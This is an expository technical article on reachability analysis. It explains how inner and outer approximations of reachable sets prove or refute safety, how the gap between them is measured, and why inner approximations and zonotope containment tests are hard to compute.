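# Inner approximations and two-sided bounds on reachable sets

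## Reachable sets and what inner and outer approximations prove

Reachability analysis, a part of control theory and formal verification, studies which states a system can reach, given where it may start and what may disturb it. These states form the reachable set. Engineers can use it to check whether a car might hit an obstacle, or whether an insulin pump might let a patient's blood sugar climb too high. For most systems, nobody can compute the set exactly. But it is possible to compute a larger set guaranteed to contain it, called an outer approximation, and sometimes a smaller set guaranteed to lie inside it, called an inner approximation. An outer approximation can prove that the system cannot reach a given state, and an inner approximation can prove that it can. When both are known, the gap between them limits how much the outer approximation can overestimate the reachable set.

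### Forward and backward reachable sets

A dynamical system has a state, which is a list of n numbers such as positions, speeds or temperatures, and a rule by which the state changes. In continuous time the rule is a differential equation,

x′(t) = f(x(t), w(t)),

where x is the state, x′ its rate of change, and w an outside input that can take any value in a bounded set W at any moment. In discrete time the rule gives the next state directly: xₖ₊₁ = f(xₖ, wₖ). Pick one starting state x₀ from the initial set X₀ and one course of the input over time, and a single path through the state space follows, the trajectory ξ(t; x₀, w). Althoff, Frehse and Girard (2021), in *Set Propagation Techniques for Reachability Analysis*, define the reachable set at time t as the end points of all such trajectories,

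R(t) = { ξ(t; x₀, w) : x₀ ∈ X₀ and w(s) ∈ W for every s from 0 to t },

and the reachable set over an interval [0, T] as the union of the sets R(t) for all t in the interval. Many authors call that union a reachable tube.

As a running example, suppose the temperature difference between a room and the outdoors halves every hour, while sun and draughts add or remove up to one degree. If xₖ is the difference after k hours, then xₖ₊₁ = xₖ/2 + wₖ, where wₖ lies in W = [−1, 1]. If the room starts 4 to 8 degrees warmer than the outdoors, the difference lies in [1, 5] after one hour and in [−0.5, 3.5] after two. Every value in those ranges can occur, so they are the exact reachable sets. Across the start and the two hourly readings, the reachable set is [−0.5, 8]. Checking only at two hours would miss the reachable values above 3.5 degrees.

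Running many simulations is a poor substitute for computing with sets. In *Reachability Analysis for Cyber-Physical Systems*, Chen and Sankaranarayanan describe a system with three variables and four operating modes in which only 6 of 5,000 random trajectories enter one of the modes. They have also encountered more realistic systems where nearly 100 million random simulations missed a safety violation that a more exhaustive method found quite easily.

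The backward reachable set of a target contains the states from which the system reaches that target, at a given time or at some time within an interval. Without inputs, it is the forward reachable set of the target under the same equation run in reverse. When both a controller and a disturbance act on the system, the definition must specify which of them drives the system towards the target. *Backward Reachability Analysis of Perturbed Continuous-Time Linear Systems Using Set Propagation* (Wetzlinger and Althoff, 2023) treats the two cases separately. If the target is an obstacle, the paper uses the *minimal* backward reachable set, which contains the states from which some disturbance can drive the system into the obstacle whatever the controller does. If the target is a goal, it uses the *maximal* set, which contains the states that some control can steer into the goal despite the worst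 disturbance.

Forward and backward sets are not always interchangeable. Mitchell (2006), in *Comparing Forward and Backward Reachability as Tools for Safety Analysis*, examined eight forward and backward constructions. Any of them supports a safety analysis if the input is adversarial, but if the input is chosen to keep the system safe, only the backward set over a time interval always gives the right answer. The forward set defined above can fail because it pools the trajectories from every starting state under every input, which hides whether some input could have kept a particular starting state safe. According to Mitchell, however, backward constructions are more prone to numerical problems.

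### Why exact sets are rare

Reachability is undecidable even for some simple classes of system, meaning that no algorithm can answer every instance of the question in finitely many steps. Althoff and colleagues note that for linear systems in discrete time, the question is decidable when the inputs are unconstrained but undecidable when they must come from a finite union of affine subspaces (points, lines, planes and their higher-dimensional relatives). Chen and Sankaranarayanan add that it is also undecidable for nonlinear systems without switching, and for systems of three or more variables that move at a constant velocity within each region of the state space. For linear systems over a finite time, mathematicians have proved decidability only by assuming Schanuel's conjecture, an open problem in number theory.

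In other cases, the obstacle is the amount of computation. *Efficient Norm-Based Reachable Sets via Iterative Dynamic Programming* (2025) notes that computing the set by brute force would take infinitely many simulations. Wetzlinger, Kochdumper and colleagues (2022) write in *Fully-Automated Verification of Linear Systems Using Inner- and Outer-Approximations of Reachable Sets* that even for linear systems, the easy case, the exact set can be computed only "in rare special cases".

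### What each approximation proves

Write I for an inner approximation, R for the true reachable set and O for an outer approximation. The definitions are then a chain of inclusions:

I ⊆ R ⊆ O.

Goubault and Putot (2021), in *Tractable higher-order under-approximating AE extensions for non-linear systems*, spell out both inclusions as statements of the form "for all, there exists". That O is an outer approximation means that for every start and every input there exists a point of O where the trajectory ends. That I is an inner approximation means that for every point of I there exists a start and an input that lead there. (These authors, like many others, speak of over- and under-approximations.)

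In the room example, R = [1, 5] after one hour. Suppose a computation has produced O = [0, 6] and I = [2, 4]. A safety rule forbids differences above some limit.

- With a limit of 7 degrees, O contains no forbidden value. R lies inside O, so the room is safe.
- With a limit of 3.5, I contains forbidden values. I lies inside R, so some start and some weather break the rule.
- With a limit of 5.5, O contains forbidden values and I does not. The room is in fact safe.
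- With a limit of 4.5, O again contains forbidden values and I does not. This time the room can break the rule.

O and I provide the same evidence at 5.5 as at 4.5, even though the truth differs. An outer approximation that touches the unsafe states therefore proves neither safety nor a violation, because the overlap may consist of states the system can reach or of extra states that the computation added. Wetzlinger (2024), in *Toward Automated Verification of Dynamical Systems Using Forward and Backward Reachability Analysis*, draws the same four cases in the plane and concludes that a verdict depends on both approximations being tight enough.

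Chen and Sankaranarayanan show outer approximations of a patient's blood glucose over 24 hours under two versions of an insulin pump's control algorithm. For one version, the computed set stays below 260 mg/dl, which proves that the patient's glucose does too. For the other, the analysis fails to prove this bound, but the failure doesn't show whether glucose can exceed 260 mg/dl. An inner approximation that reached above 260 would prove that it can, and a tighter outer approximation might prove that it cannot.

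In *Computing Non-Convex Inner-Approximations of Reachable Sets for Nonlinear Continuous Systems*, Kochdumper and Althoff use outer approximations for unsafe states and inner approximations for goals. An inner approximation is the right choice for proving that the goal is attainable. If the inner approximation I covers the goal, every goal state is the end point of some trajectory, though different goal states may need different starts. Proving that *every* trajectory ends in the goal requires an outer approximation that fits inside the goal. The table lists the cases for the time or interval that the approximation covers.

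| What one finds | If the set is an outer approximation | If the set is an inner approximation |
|---|---|---|
| It is disjoint from the unsafe states | No trajectory reaches them | Nothing |
| It meets the unsafe states | Nothing | Some trajectory reaches them |
| It lies inside the goal (at one time, and is not empty) | Every trajectory is in the goal at that time | At least one trajectory is in the goal at that time |
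| It covers the whole goal | Nothing | Every goal state is attainable |
| It leaves out part of the goal | Those goal states are unattainable | Nothing |
| A start lies outside the minimal backward set of the unsafe states | Some control keeps this start clear of them | Nothing |
| A start lies inside the maximal backward set of the goal | Nothing | Some control brings this start into the goal |

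The union of inner approximations at a few separate times is an inner approximation of the set reachable over the whole time interval. Serry and Liu (2021) base their method on this fact in *Under-Approximate Reachability Analysis for a Class of Linear Systems with Inputs*. A union of outer approximations at separate times need not contain every state reached during the interval, because a trajectory may leave the union between two of those times and then return. Outer methods therefore have to account for the states reached during each time step. Wetzlinger and colleagues do so by joining the sets at both ends of the step with straight lines and then enlarging the result to allow for the curvature of the trajectories.

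All these proofs concern the model, not the real machine. An engineer who is unsure of the model can enlarge the disturbance set W until the model covers every behaviour of the machine. An outer approximation of the enlarged model's reachable set then contains every state the machine can reach. But an inner approximation may contain states that only the added disturbances can produce, so a violation found there may not be possible in the machine.

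### Boxes, ellipsoids, zonotopes and their arithmetic

A computer needs a finite description of a set, and most methods use a few standard shapes. A *box* is defined by one interval for each coordinate. In the plane, it is a rectangle with sides parallel to the axes. An *ellipsoid* is the set of points x with (x − c)ᵀQ(x − c) ≤ 1, where c is the centre and the positive definite matrix Q fixes the lengths and directions of the axes. In the plane, it is a filled ellipse.

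A *zonotope* is the set of all points c + α₁g₁ + … + αₚgₚ with each αᵢ between −1 and 1, where c is its centre and the vectors g₁, …, gₚ are its generators. Dragging a line segment along a second segment sweeps out a parallelogram, and dragging the parallelogram along a third sweeps out a hexagon whose opposite sides are parallel and equal. For example, the zonotope with centre (0, 0) and generators (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1) is a hexagon with corners at (2, 2), (2, 0), (0, −2), (−2, −2), (−2, 0) and (0, 2). A box is the special case with one generator along each axis.

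The choice of shape alone can create a gap between the inner and outer approximations. Take the square [−1, 1] × [−1, 1], of area 4, and a system that rotates it by 45 degrees at each step. After one step the true set is a diamond, still of area 4. The smallest box around the diamond has area 8, and the largest box inside it has area 2. If the next step starts from these boxes, the areas become 16 and 1, while the true set still has area 4. The build-up of outer error from step to step is called the wrapping effect. Zonotopes avoid it in this example because a rotation only rotates their generators. But zonotopes, boxes and ellipsoids are always convex. The reachable set of a linear system at a single time is also convex if X₀ and W are convex, but Althoff and colleagues point out that nonlinear systems generally produce non-convex sets, which these three shapes can only fit loosely.

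Two operations recur in almost every method. The *Minkowski sum* A ⊕ B adds every point of A to every point of B. In the room, halving the initial set [4, 8] gives [2, 4], and the weather contributes [−1, 1]:

[2, 4] ⊕ [−1, 1] = [1, 5],

which is the reachable set after one hour. For zonotopes the sum is exact and cheap: add the centres and pool the generators. Two ellipsoids generally add up to something that is no longer an ellipsoid, so a method that uses them must approximate again.

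The *Minkowski difference* A ⊖ B is the set of points p for which B, shifted by p, lies inside A. For example, [1, 5] ⊖ [−1, 1] = [2, 4]. The difference undoes the sum here, but adding B back to A ⊖ B does not always recover A. Subtracting a small disc from a square gives a smaller square, and adding the disc back gives a square with rounded corners. If no shifted copy of B fits inside A, the difference is empty.

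Both operations appear when we compute backwards. Suppose the room should be 0 to 3 degrees warmer than the outdoors after one hour. If w is a heating and cooling system under our control, a start is good when *some* w in [−1, 1] brings it into the target, so the good starts are 2([0, 3] ⊕ [−1, 1]) = [−2, 8]. If w is the weather, a start is good only when *every* w in [−1, 1] brings it into the target, so the good starts are 2([0, 3] ⊖ [−1, 1]) = [2, 4]. The Minkowski difference can also turn an outer approximation into an inner one. Wetzlinger and colleagues bound how far their outer set can lie from the true one, then use a Minkowski difference to remove the excess.

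### The late start of inner approximations

Safety verification requires outer approximations, so most research has focused on them. Serry and Liu attribute the large number of outer methods to the need to account for every possible behaviour of a system, and the survey by Althoff and colleagues concentrates on outer approximations because practitioners use them more often. Inner approximations have received less attention. Kochdumper and Althoff cite established inner methods for linear systems, some using zonotopes and others ellipsoids, but they describe inner methods for nonlinear continuous systems as a recent development.

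Interest has since grown, and Serry and Liu list four reasons: estimating which states a controller with limited means can reach, finding initial states from which all trajectories meet a specification, proving that a system can reach unsafe states, and measuring the accuracy of outer approximations. Existing methods still don't cover every case. Hybrid systems, for example, combine continuous motion with discrete jumps between modes. In a review of the field, Wetzlinger knew of no method that carries an inner approximation through such a jump, although proving a violation after the jump would require it. Many of the newer methods also depend on earlier work on outer approximations. Kochdumper and Althoff shrink an outer approximation until what remains is provably inside the true set. *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) computes inner approximations of backward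 reachable sets for systems controlled by neural networks, and assumes that the user can compute an outer one.

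## Measuring the gap between an inner and an outer approximation

Goubault and Putot point out that an inner approximation I and an outer approximation O together measure how conservative an analysis is, even though the reachable set R is unknown.

### The gap inequality

Turning this into numbers requires a distance between sets. For closed, bounded and non-empty sets A and B, let h(A, B) be the greatest distance from any point of A to its nearest point of B:

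h(A, B) = max over a ∈ A of ( min over b ∈ B of ‖a − b‖ ).

The Hausdorff distance d(A, B) is the larger of h(A, B) and h(B, A). If A lies inside B, each point of A is its own nearest point in B, so h(A, B) = 0 and the Hausdorff distance is h(B, A).

Now suppose that I ⊆ R ⊆ O, and take any point of O. Every point of I also belongs to R, so the nearest point of R is at least as close as the nearest point of I. This holds for every point of O, including the one farthest from R, and therefore

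d(R, O) = h(O, R) ≤ h(O, I) = d(I, O).

The right-hand side involves only the two computed sets, and it also bounds how far R extends beyond I. Every point of R belongs to O, so no point of R is farther from I than the farthest point of O is, and d(I, R) ≤ d(I, O). Similarly, because vol(I) ≤ vol(R), the excess volume vol(O) − vol(R) is at most vol(O) − vol(I), and R fills at least the fraction vol(I)/vol(O) of O.

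For example, let I = [−0.8, 0.8], R = [−1, 1] and O = [−1.3, 1.3]. Someone who knows only I and O can certify that O extends at most 0.5 too far on each side. The true excess is 0.3, and the other 0.2 consists of reachable states that I misses. But the same I and O would also be valid if R were [−0.8, 0.8], which would make O responsible for the whole gap, or [−1.3, 1.3], which would make O exact. A wide gap therefore doesn't show which approximation is loose, although a narrow gap proves that both are accurate. By the triangle inequality, the errors of I and O add up to at least the gap, so at least one of them is at least half the gap.

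The outer approximation can also be looser at one end of a range and the inner approximation looser at the other. For the range of x² − x when x lies between 2 and 3, Goubault and Putot compute the inner approximation [2.25, 5.25] and the outer approximation [1.25, 6.25]. The gap is 1 at both ends. The true range is [2, 6], so the outer approximation accounts for three quarters of the gap at the lower end and only one quarter at the upper end.

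Wetzlinger and colleagues use the inequality in their proofs. One of their error terms comes from inputs that vary over time. They enclose the effect of these inputs from outside and compare the enclosure with the set that constant inputs alone produce. That set is an inner approximation because constant inputs are permitted, so its distance from the enclosure bounds the enclosure's error. Their algorithm adds several such bounds and shortens the time step until the total is below a limit the user chooses. They note that with other common tools the distance to the true set remains unknown, so an apparent violation may be spurious.

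A safety check can remain undecided only if every unsafe point in O lies within d(I, O) of a safe state. If a point in O is farther than that from every safe state, then I contains a point within d(I, O) of it. That point is also unsafe, and because it is reachable, it proves a violation.

### Width ratios and volume ratios

A distance of 0.5 may be large for one system and negligible for another, so many authors report ratios. The width of a set A in a direction v is the length of the shadow that A casts on a line in that direction:

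w(A, v) = max over x ∈ A of v·x − min over x ∈ A of v·x.

Ren, Liang and colleagues (2024) divide the width of the inner set by that of the outer set in several directions and report the smallest ratio, a measure they adapt from Kochdumper and Althoff (*Inner-approximate Reachability Computation via Zonotopic Boundary Analysis*). In the interval example, this ratio is 1.6/2.6, or about 0.62, while the true set is 0.77 times as wide as the outer set. If I is guaranteed to lie inside R and O is guaranteed to contain it, a ratio of 0.8 proves that O is at most 1.25 times as wide as R in each direction tested.

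The volume ratio vol(I)/vol(O) can fall as the number of state variables grows, even if I stays equally close to O along each axis. If I and O are boxes and I has 0.9 of O's width along each axis, I fills 81% of O in two dimensions but only about 28% in twelve, since 0.9¹² ≈ 0.28. *A Comparison of Set-Based Observers for Nonlinear Systems* (2026), which compares methods that enclose a system's unknown state in a set, allows for dimension by taking the nth root of the volume, where n is the number of state variables. Taking the twelfth root of the 28% ratio gives back 0.9. The paper uses the volume of the smallest axis-aligned box around each set, because exact volumes are infeasible to compute for some types of set. Using these boxes would not give a certified volume ratio, since the box around I can have more volume than I. The paper also divides each method's score by the best score among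 the methods, which shows which method is tightest but not how close its set is to the true one.

Ren and colleagues measure widths only along the coordinate axes, which can miss a gap completely. Take the square [−1, 1] × [−1, 1] as O and the diamond with corners (±1, 0) and (0, ±1) as I. Both have width 2 along each axis, so the width ratio is 1. Yet the diamond has half the square's area and is half as wide along the diagonal, and each corner of the square is about 0.71 away from it. For the twelve-dimensional versions of these shapes, the width ratio is still 1 along the axes but 1/12 along the main diagonal, and the volume ratio is about two billionths. *A Comparison of Set-Based Observers for Nonlinear Systems* reduces the dependence on the axes by averaging the widths in 10n random directions, though an average can still obscure a large gap in a single direction.

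The width ratio also doesn't detect holes in I. If O is [−1, 1] and I consists of the two pieces [−1, −0.9] and [0.9, 1], the width ratio is 1, but the volume ratio is only 0.1 and the Hausdorff distance is 0.9, because the point 0 is that far from I. For other shapes, the volume ratio can indicate a small gap when the Hausdorff distance is large. A long, thin spike on O, for example, adds a lot to the Hausdorff distance and almost nothing to the volume.

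### Certified and estimated gaps

A gap is certified if I provably lies inside R, O provably contains R, and the reported number doesn't understate the difference between I and O. Ren and colleagues' published ratios fail the second condition. Their inner sets are guaranteed to lie inside R, but the ratios compare these sets with the box around 1,000 simulated end points. They chose this box to compare their method fairly with an older one, and it does hold both methods to the same standard. But the box can be smaller than the true extent of R, which makes the ratio too high. If simulated points in the interval example spanned only [−0.9, 0.9], the ratio would be 0.89, compared with 0.8 against R and 0.62 against O.

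How far such a box falls short depends on the shape of the set. When 1,000 points are drawn uniformly at random from a box-shaped set, they span on average 99.8% of each side, whatever the dimension. In a twelve-dimensional ball, they span only about three quarters of the diameter along each axis, because very little of the ball's volume lies near the ends of any one axis.

Simulated points can still contribute to a certified gap. If the numerical integration error is accounted for, each end point is a reachable state, so the points form an inner approximation. The greatest distance from any point in O to its nearest end point bounds how far O extends beyond R. However, a finite set of points has no volume, and a box drawn around them may include unreachable states. *Fundamental Limits of Sampling-Based Reachability* (2026) finds that, with enough random samples, an estimate containing every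 sampled end point probably comes close to every state in R, but a separate bound is needed to limit how far the estimate extends beyond R.

The inner and outer sets can both be certified even when the number comparing them is only an estimate. *Reachable sets under Kolmogorov dynamics in the probability simplex* (2026) derives inner and outer bounds on the probability distributions that a process can reach, and plots their volume ratio against the dimension. The outer volume has an exact formula, but the inner volume has no elementary formula, so the paper estimates it from 1.5 million random points per dimension. If the inner set filled one ten-thousandth of the sampled region, about 150 points would land in it, and the estimate would have a statistical error of about 8%.

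Other recent work does provide certified gaps. *Explicit Bounds on the Hausdorff Distance for Truncated mRPI Sets* (2025) studies the smallest set that a linear system with disturbances never leaves once it is inside. This set is a Minkowski sum of infinitely many terms, and keeping only the first N gives an inner approximation. The paper proves that its Hausdorff distance from the full set is at most

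rγᴺ/(1 − γ),

where r is the radius of the disturbance set and γ < 1 is a factor by which each step shrinks distances. In the room from the previous section, r = 1 and γ = 1/2. The full set is [−2, 2], and the first five terms give [−1.9375, 1.9375]. The formula gives 0.0625, which is exactly the distance between them. Enlarging the inner set by the bound turns it into an outer approximation, so one computation yields both sides.

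*Solving quantified constraint satisfaction problems with applications to control* (Goubault, Herath Mudiyanselage and Putot, 2026) computes both approximations from a paving. The algorithm tries to prove that each box lies inside or outside the solution set, and halves the undetermined boxes until they are no wider than a chosen limit. The boxes proved inside form I, and adding the undetermined ones gives O. The total volume of the undetermined boxes is therefore a certified upper bound on how much the volume of O exceeds that of the solution set.

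In one example, the solution set consists of three intervals with a total length of about 0.93. If the tests were perfect, only boxes at the six end points would remain undetermined, and with a box size limit of 0.01 their total length would be about 0.06. Real tests also leave some boxes undetermined that lie wholly inside or outside the set. The limit therefore controls the size of each undetermined box, but not the total volume of these boxes.

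*Convexity of reachable sets of nonlinear ordinary differential equations* (2012) notes that inner and outer polyhedra can approximate a convex reachable set R as closely as desired. In the plane, a polygon whose corners are boundary points of R lies inside R, and the tangent lines at those points form a polygon that encloses R. For a disc of radius 1, the Hausdorff distance between the two polygons is about 0.16 with eight evenly spaced points and about 0.04 with sixteen. The inner polygon is guaranteed to lie inside R only if R is convex, because otherwise a straight line between two reachable states may leave the set.

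### What the gap doesn't measure

A gap compares two approximations of a model's reachable set, so it does not measure errors in the model. In the room example, the initial set [4, 8] and weather that adds or removes up to one degree give the exact reachable set [1, 5] after an hour, and the gap is zero. It remains zero even if the model's bound on the weather is wrong. If the real weather never adds or removes more than half a degree, the true range is [1.5, 4.5], and the computed range is too wide by half a degree on each side. If the weather can add or remove 1.5 degrees, the difference can reach 5.5, and a proof that it stays below 5.2 does not hold for the real room.

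Simplifying a model before the analysis raises the same problem. *Certified Reachable Sets for Nonlinear Reaction–Diffusion Systems* (2026) replaces a system whose state varies across space with a reduced model that has finitely many variables. Under certain conditions, the paper's method can guarantee a bound on the distance between the reduced model's reachable set and the computed enclosure. That bound doesn't include the error of the reduction, which has to be bounded separately.

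If the model error has known bounds, both approximations can account for it. *Online Guaranteed Reachable Set Approximation for Systems with Changed Dynamics* (2022) starts from the reachable set of the original system and derives inner and outer approximations for the changed one by analysing how far the two systems' trajectories deviate from each other.

The gap inequality also requires I and O to approximate the same set. *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* distinguishes the states that must reach a target, whatever the disturbance, from those that may reach it. An inner approximation of the first set and an outer approximation of the second can be far apart even if both are exact. In *Convex computation of regions of attraction from data using Sums-of-Squares programming* (2025), a similar difference reflects uncertainty about the model. The outer approximation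 covers the initial states from which at least one system consistent with the data reaches the target within the constraints, and the inner approximation contains only initial states from which every such system does. If the real system is consistent with the data, its set of successful initial states lies between the two, and the gap includes both computation error and the model uncertainty that remains given the data.

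## Why inner approximations are harder to compute

An outer method can correct for any error whose size it can bound. If rounding or a neglected term moves each end point by at most 0.1, widening the computed set by 0.1 on every side restores the guarantee. Shrinking an inner approximation by 0.1 also requires a proof that every state left in the set is the end point of a real trajectory.

### Every claimed state needs a start

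Suppose a system with one variable starts anywhere in [−1, 1] and moves from x to x + e(x), where e is an unknown function with values between −0.1 and 0.1. Adding the two ranges gives the outer approximation [−1.1, 1.1]. Shrinking the starting range by 0.1 at each end gives the inner candidate [−0.9, 0.9], which can contain unreachable states. If e(x) is 0.1 for x ≥ 0 and −0.1 for x < 0, the system cannot reach any state between −0.1 and 0.1, but the outer approximation still contains every state it can reach.

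If e is continuous, the inner candidate is also correct, but this is harder to prove. Each z in [−0.9, 0.9] needs a start x in [−1, 1] with x + e(x) = z, or equivalently x = z − e(x). The right-hand side is a continuous function of x with values in [−1, 1]. By Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, a continuous function from a box into itself maps at least one point to itself, and that point is the required start. The theorem holds in any number of dimensions and shows that the start exists without computing it. Goubault and Putot use it to prove their inner approximations of nonlinear functions correct.

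Those inner approximations also depend on outer ones. The method needs outer bounds on the function's value at the centre of the initial box and on its derivatives. Looser bounds shrink the inner approximation and enlarge the outer one, which widens the gap between them.

Unlike outer methods, inner methods can leave out part of the initial set, because whatever the system reaches from the rest is still reachable. An outer method that left out even one initial state could miss a violation. For inner methods, Goubault and Putot suggest dropping regions where a derivative is close to zero or very sensitive to the inputs.

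### The wrapping effect on both sides

In the earlier example of a square that turns by 45 degrees at each step, fitting new boxes doubles the outer area and halves the inner area every time, so after k steps the outer area is 4·2ᵏ and the inner area is 4/2ᵏ. After eight steps, the true set has made a full turn and is back to the original square. The outer box has area 1,024 and the inner box has area 1/64, so the volume ratio is 1/65,536, even though each box was the best possible fit at its step.

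So far, the wrapping effect has affected the outer and inner boxes alike. Now suppose that each step also moves every state by an unknown continuous error of up to 0.1 in each coordinate. The outer method moves each side of its box outward by 0.1, and the inner method must move each side inward by 0.1. The table gives half the side length of each box.

| Step | Outer, no error | Outer, with error | Inner, no error | Inner, with error |
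|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1.41 | 1.51 | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| 2 | 2 | 2.24 | 0.5 | 0.33 |
| 3 | 2.83 | 3.27 | 0.35 | 0.13 |
| 4 | 4 | 4.72 | 0.25 | empty |

After four steps, the error has made the outer box 18% wider and the inner box empty. The true set still contains a disc of radius 0.43, because the initial square contains a disc of radius 1 whose radius shrinks by at most 0.1·√2 at each step. The empty set is a valid inner approximation of every set, but it doesn't show that any state is reachable.

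If a method computes each inner set from the previous one, an empty set at one step makes every later set empty. Goubault and Putot compare such a method with one that starts from the initial set each time and treats all k steps as a single function. The second method can return an empty set at one step and a non-empty set later, because it carries only outer approximations forward. It requires more computation because it must differentiate the function for all k steps.

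Inner sets are especially likely to be empty for systems that settle down quickly. If one coordinate halves at every step, a range of [−1, 1] shrinks to less than 0.001 on either side of zero after ten steps. Subtracting an error term of 0.001 then leaves the inner range empty, while adding it gives an outer range of only about 0.002 on either side.

After one turn, the square becomes a diamond with corners (±√2, 0) and (0, ±√2). This diamond also shows why exact ranges for each coordinate don't give an inner box. Both coordinates range over [−√2, √2], but combining the ranges gives the outer box, whose corner (√2, √2) the system cannot reach. An anticlockwise turn takes (x, y) to ((x − y)/√2, (x + y)/√2), so the first coordinate reaches √2 only from the start (1, −1) and the second only from (1, 1). No start produces both values. A box made of separately computed outer ranges always contains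 the reachable set, but an inner box requires that, for each point in it, a single start produces every coordinate.

One of Goubault and Putot's examples is the function (2x₁² − x₁x₂ − 1, x₁² + x₂² − 2), with both variables between 0.9 and 1.1. For each coordinate, their inner range [−0.38, 0.38] is close to their outer range [−0.42, 0.42]. The image contains the square [−0.13, 0.13] × [−0.13, 0.13], but their basic method finds only empty inner boxes. Replacing the box with a parallelogram aligned with the image gives a non-empty result. Kochdumper and Althoff consider inner ranges for single coordinates useful for simple verification tasks but generally insufficient for more complex ones.

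### Flat sets, seams and isolated points

Some reachable sets have no interior. If both coordinates of the next state equal (x₁ + x₂)/2, the square [−1, 1] × [−1, 1] collapses to the line segment from (−1, −1) to (1, 1). Any box around this segment is an outer approximation, but no box with a positive area fits inside it. *On the co-NP-Completeness of the Zonotope Containment Problem* (Kulmburg and Althoff, 2021) shows that a zonotope in n dimensions has an interior only if its generators span all n dimensions.

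The inner approximation could itself be a segment, but it would have to lie on exactly the same line as the true set. The segment from (−1, −1) to (1, 1.000001) shares only one point with the true set, so an error in the sixth decimal place is enough to stop it being an inner approximation. Every point of such a flat set lies on its boundary, as Kulmburg, Schäfer and Althoff (2024) point out in *Approximability of the Containment Problem for Zonotopes and Ellipsotopes*. Methods that cut away an enclosure of the boundary therefore fail too.

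Splitting the initial set causes a different problem for inner approximations. According to Ren and colleagues, a common way to limit the wrapping effect is to divide the initial set into small pieces and compute the reachable set of each piece separately. The outer approximations of the pieces together cover the whole reachable set, but the inner approximations generally stop short of the edges of their pieces' images, which leaves gaps between them.

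Suppose, for instance, that a system leaves every state in [−1, 1] where it is, and that an inner method loses 0.1h² at each end of an interval of half-width h. Applied to the whole interval, the method gives [−0.9, 0.9], which has length 1.8. Applied to four equal pieces, it gives four intervals with a total length of 1.95, but with gaps of 0.0125 around −0.5, 0 and 0.5. The second result covers more, but it no longer proves that the system can reach 0, or that it can reach every state of a goal that crosses a boundary between pieces.

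The gaps between the separate inner boxes can't be filled by taking their convex hull, which Goubault and Putot warn is generally not an inner approximation. Splitting the initial set into slightly overlapping pieces can close the gaps, but then some initial states are covered twice. The number of pieces also grows quickly with the dimension. Ten pieces per axis make a million in six dimensions. Ren and colleagues therefore split only the boundary of the initial set.

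Simulated end points also don't prove that the states between them are reachable. Take the map from (r, θ) to (r cos θ, r sin θ), with r between 1 and 2 and θ between 0 and 2π. Its end points form a ring around the origin, but the origin itself is unreachable. Kochdumper and Althoff can certify a whole region from one reachable point, but only after showing that the region is connected and does not touch the boundary of the reachable set.

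### Testing whether one zonotope lies in another

Even when the exact reachable set R is known, it can be hard to check that a candidate I lies inside it. For a discrete-time linear system whose initial and disturbance sets are zonotopes, R is also a zonotope, and the computation provides its generators. Deleting a generator, or replacing two generators with their sum, always gives a zonotope inside R, so subsets built this way need no check. Other candidates, such as a box chosen by the user, need a containment test.

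The difficulty depends on how one describes the containing set. If its description is a list of inequalities v·x ≤ b, one for each flat face, it is enough to check the greatest value of v·x over the inner set. For a zonotope with centre c and generators g₁, …, gₚ, that value is

v·c + |v·g₁| + … + |v·gₚ|.

An outer method can choose the directions v and use this formula to place the faces of its approximation around R. An inner approximation must instead fit inside R, and the computation provides R's generators, not its faces. Computing the faces from the generators can take a lot of computation. A zonotope with m generators in n dimensions can have up to twice (m choose n − 1) faces, which is 335,920 for 20 generators in ten dimensions. When Kulmburg and Althoff tested zonotopes with twice as many generators as dimensions, their face-based method ran out of memory above ten dimensions.

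Testing a single point p against the generators of R is easy. A linear program, which optimises a linear expression under linear constraints, finds coefficients β₁, …, βₘ that produce p and whose largest absolute value is as small as possible. The point lies in R exactly when that value is at most 1. Kulmburg, Schäfer and Althoff express containment as the worst case over all points of I:

r = max over p ∈ I of ( min over β producing p of max |βᵢ| ),

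and I lies in R exactly when r ≤ 1. The minimum asks whether suitable coefficients *exist*, and the maximum requires an answer for *all* points of I. Checking the corners of I would be enough, because R is convex, but a box in 30 dimensions already has more than a billion corners.

Kulmburg and Althoff prove that deciding containment between zonotopes is co-NP-complete, even if the inner zonotope is a cube. A single point of I outside R is a quickly checkable proof that containment fails. But no algorithm can settle every case in polynomial time unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. The problem becomes polynomial if the dimension, or the number of generators of either zonotope, is fixed. But with a fixed dimension n, the number of faces can still grow like mⁿ⁻¹, so the exponent rises with the dimension.

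*Open Problem* (2025) asks whether an algorithm could keep the dimension out of the exponent. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (2026) proves W[1]-hardness, which rules out such an algorithm under a standard assumption in complexity theory. The question also matters for neural networks, because deciding whether a network with one hidden layer of ReLU units (which replace negative values with zero) can produce a positive output is equivalent to deciding whether one zonotope does not lie in another.

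In practice, many tools use a condition that is sufficient for containment but not necessary. Sadraddini and Tedrake (2019), in *Linear Encodings for Polytope Containment Problems*, write the inner zonotope as c₁ + G₁α and the outer one as c₂ + G₂β, where the columns of G₁ and G₂ are the generators and all coefficients lie between −1 and 1. Their test looks for a matrix Γ and a vector δ such that

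G₁ = G₂Γ and c₂ − c₁ = G₂δ,

and such that the absolute values in each row of Γ, together with the matching entry of δ, add up to at most 1. If they exist, every point of the inner zonotope satisfies

c₁ + G₁α = c₂ + G₂(Γα − δ).

The row condition keeps each entry of Γα − δ between −1 and 1, so the point lies in the outer zonotope. A linear program can find Γ and δ. The test can miss a true containment because it requires the coefficients to follow one linear rule for all points, whereas containment lets them depend on the point in any way. When the outer generators are linearly independent, each point has only one choice of coefficients, so the test is exact. For the diamond, the test accepts centred squares up to area 2, the true maximum.

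Sadraddini and Tedrake measured how much a zonotope that just fits inside another must shrink to pass the test. Across more than 10,000 random zonotopes in three to ten dimensions, the required shrinkage was below 1% in nearly 98% of cases and never above 10%. They found no failure in two dimensions, but in three dimensions they found a zonotope that fits inside another and passes only after being shrunk to 99.15% of its size. Small losses can still add up, since a method that loses 1% of the remaining width at each step keeps only about 37% of the original width after 100 steps.

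The same approach can perform much worse for other polytopes. In one two-dimensional example, the outer set is the Minkowski sum of a triangle and a thin rectangle. The test cannot confirm that this set contains itself, and accepts a scaled copy only if it is at most 68% of the original size. If the outer set is the convex hull of a list of points, the test rejects every inner set larger than a single point.

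The linear form also lets a program search for a good inner zonotope that passes the test, with R fixed and the inner zonotope's centre and generators as unknowns. If the outer zonotope is also unknown, the constraints are no longer linear.

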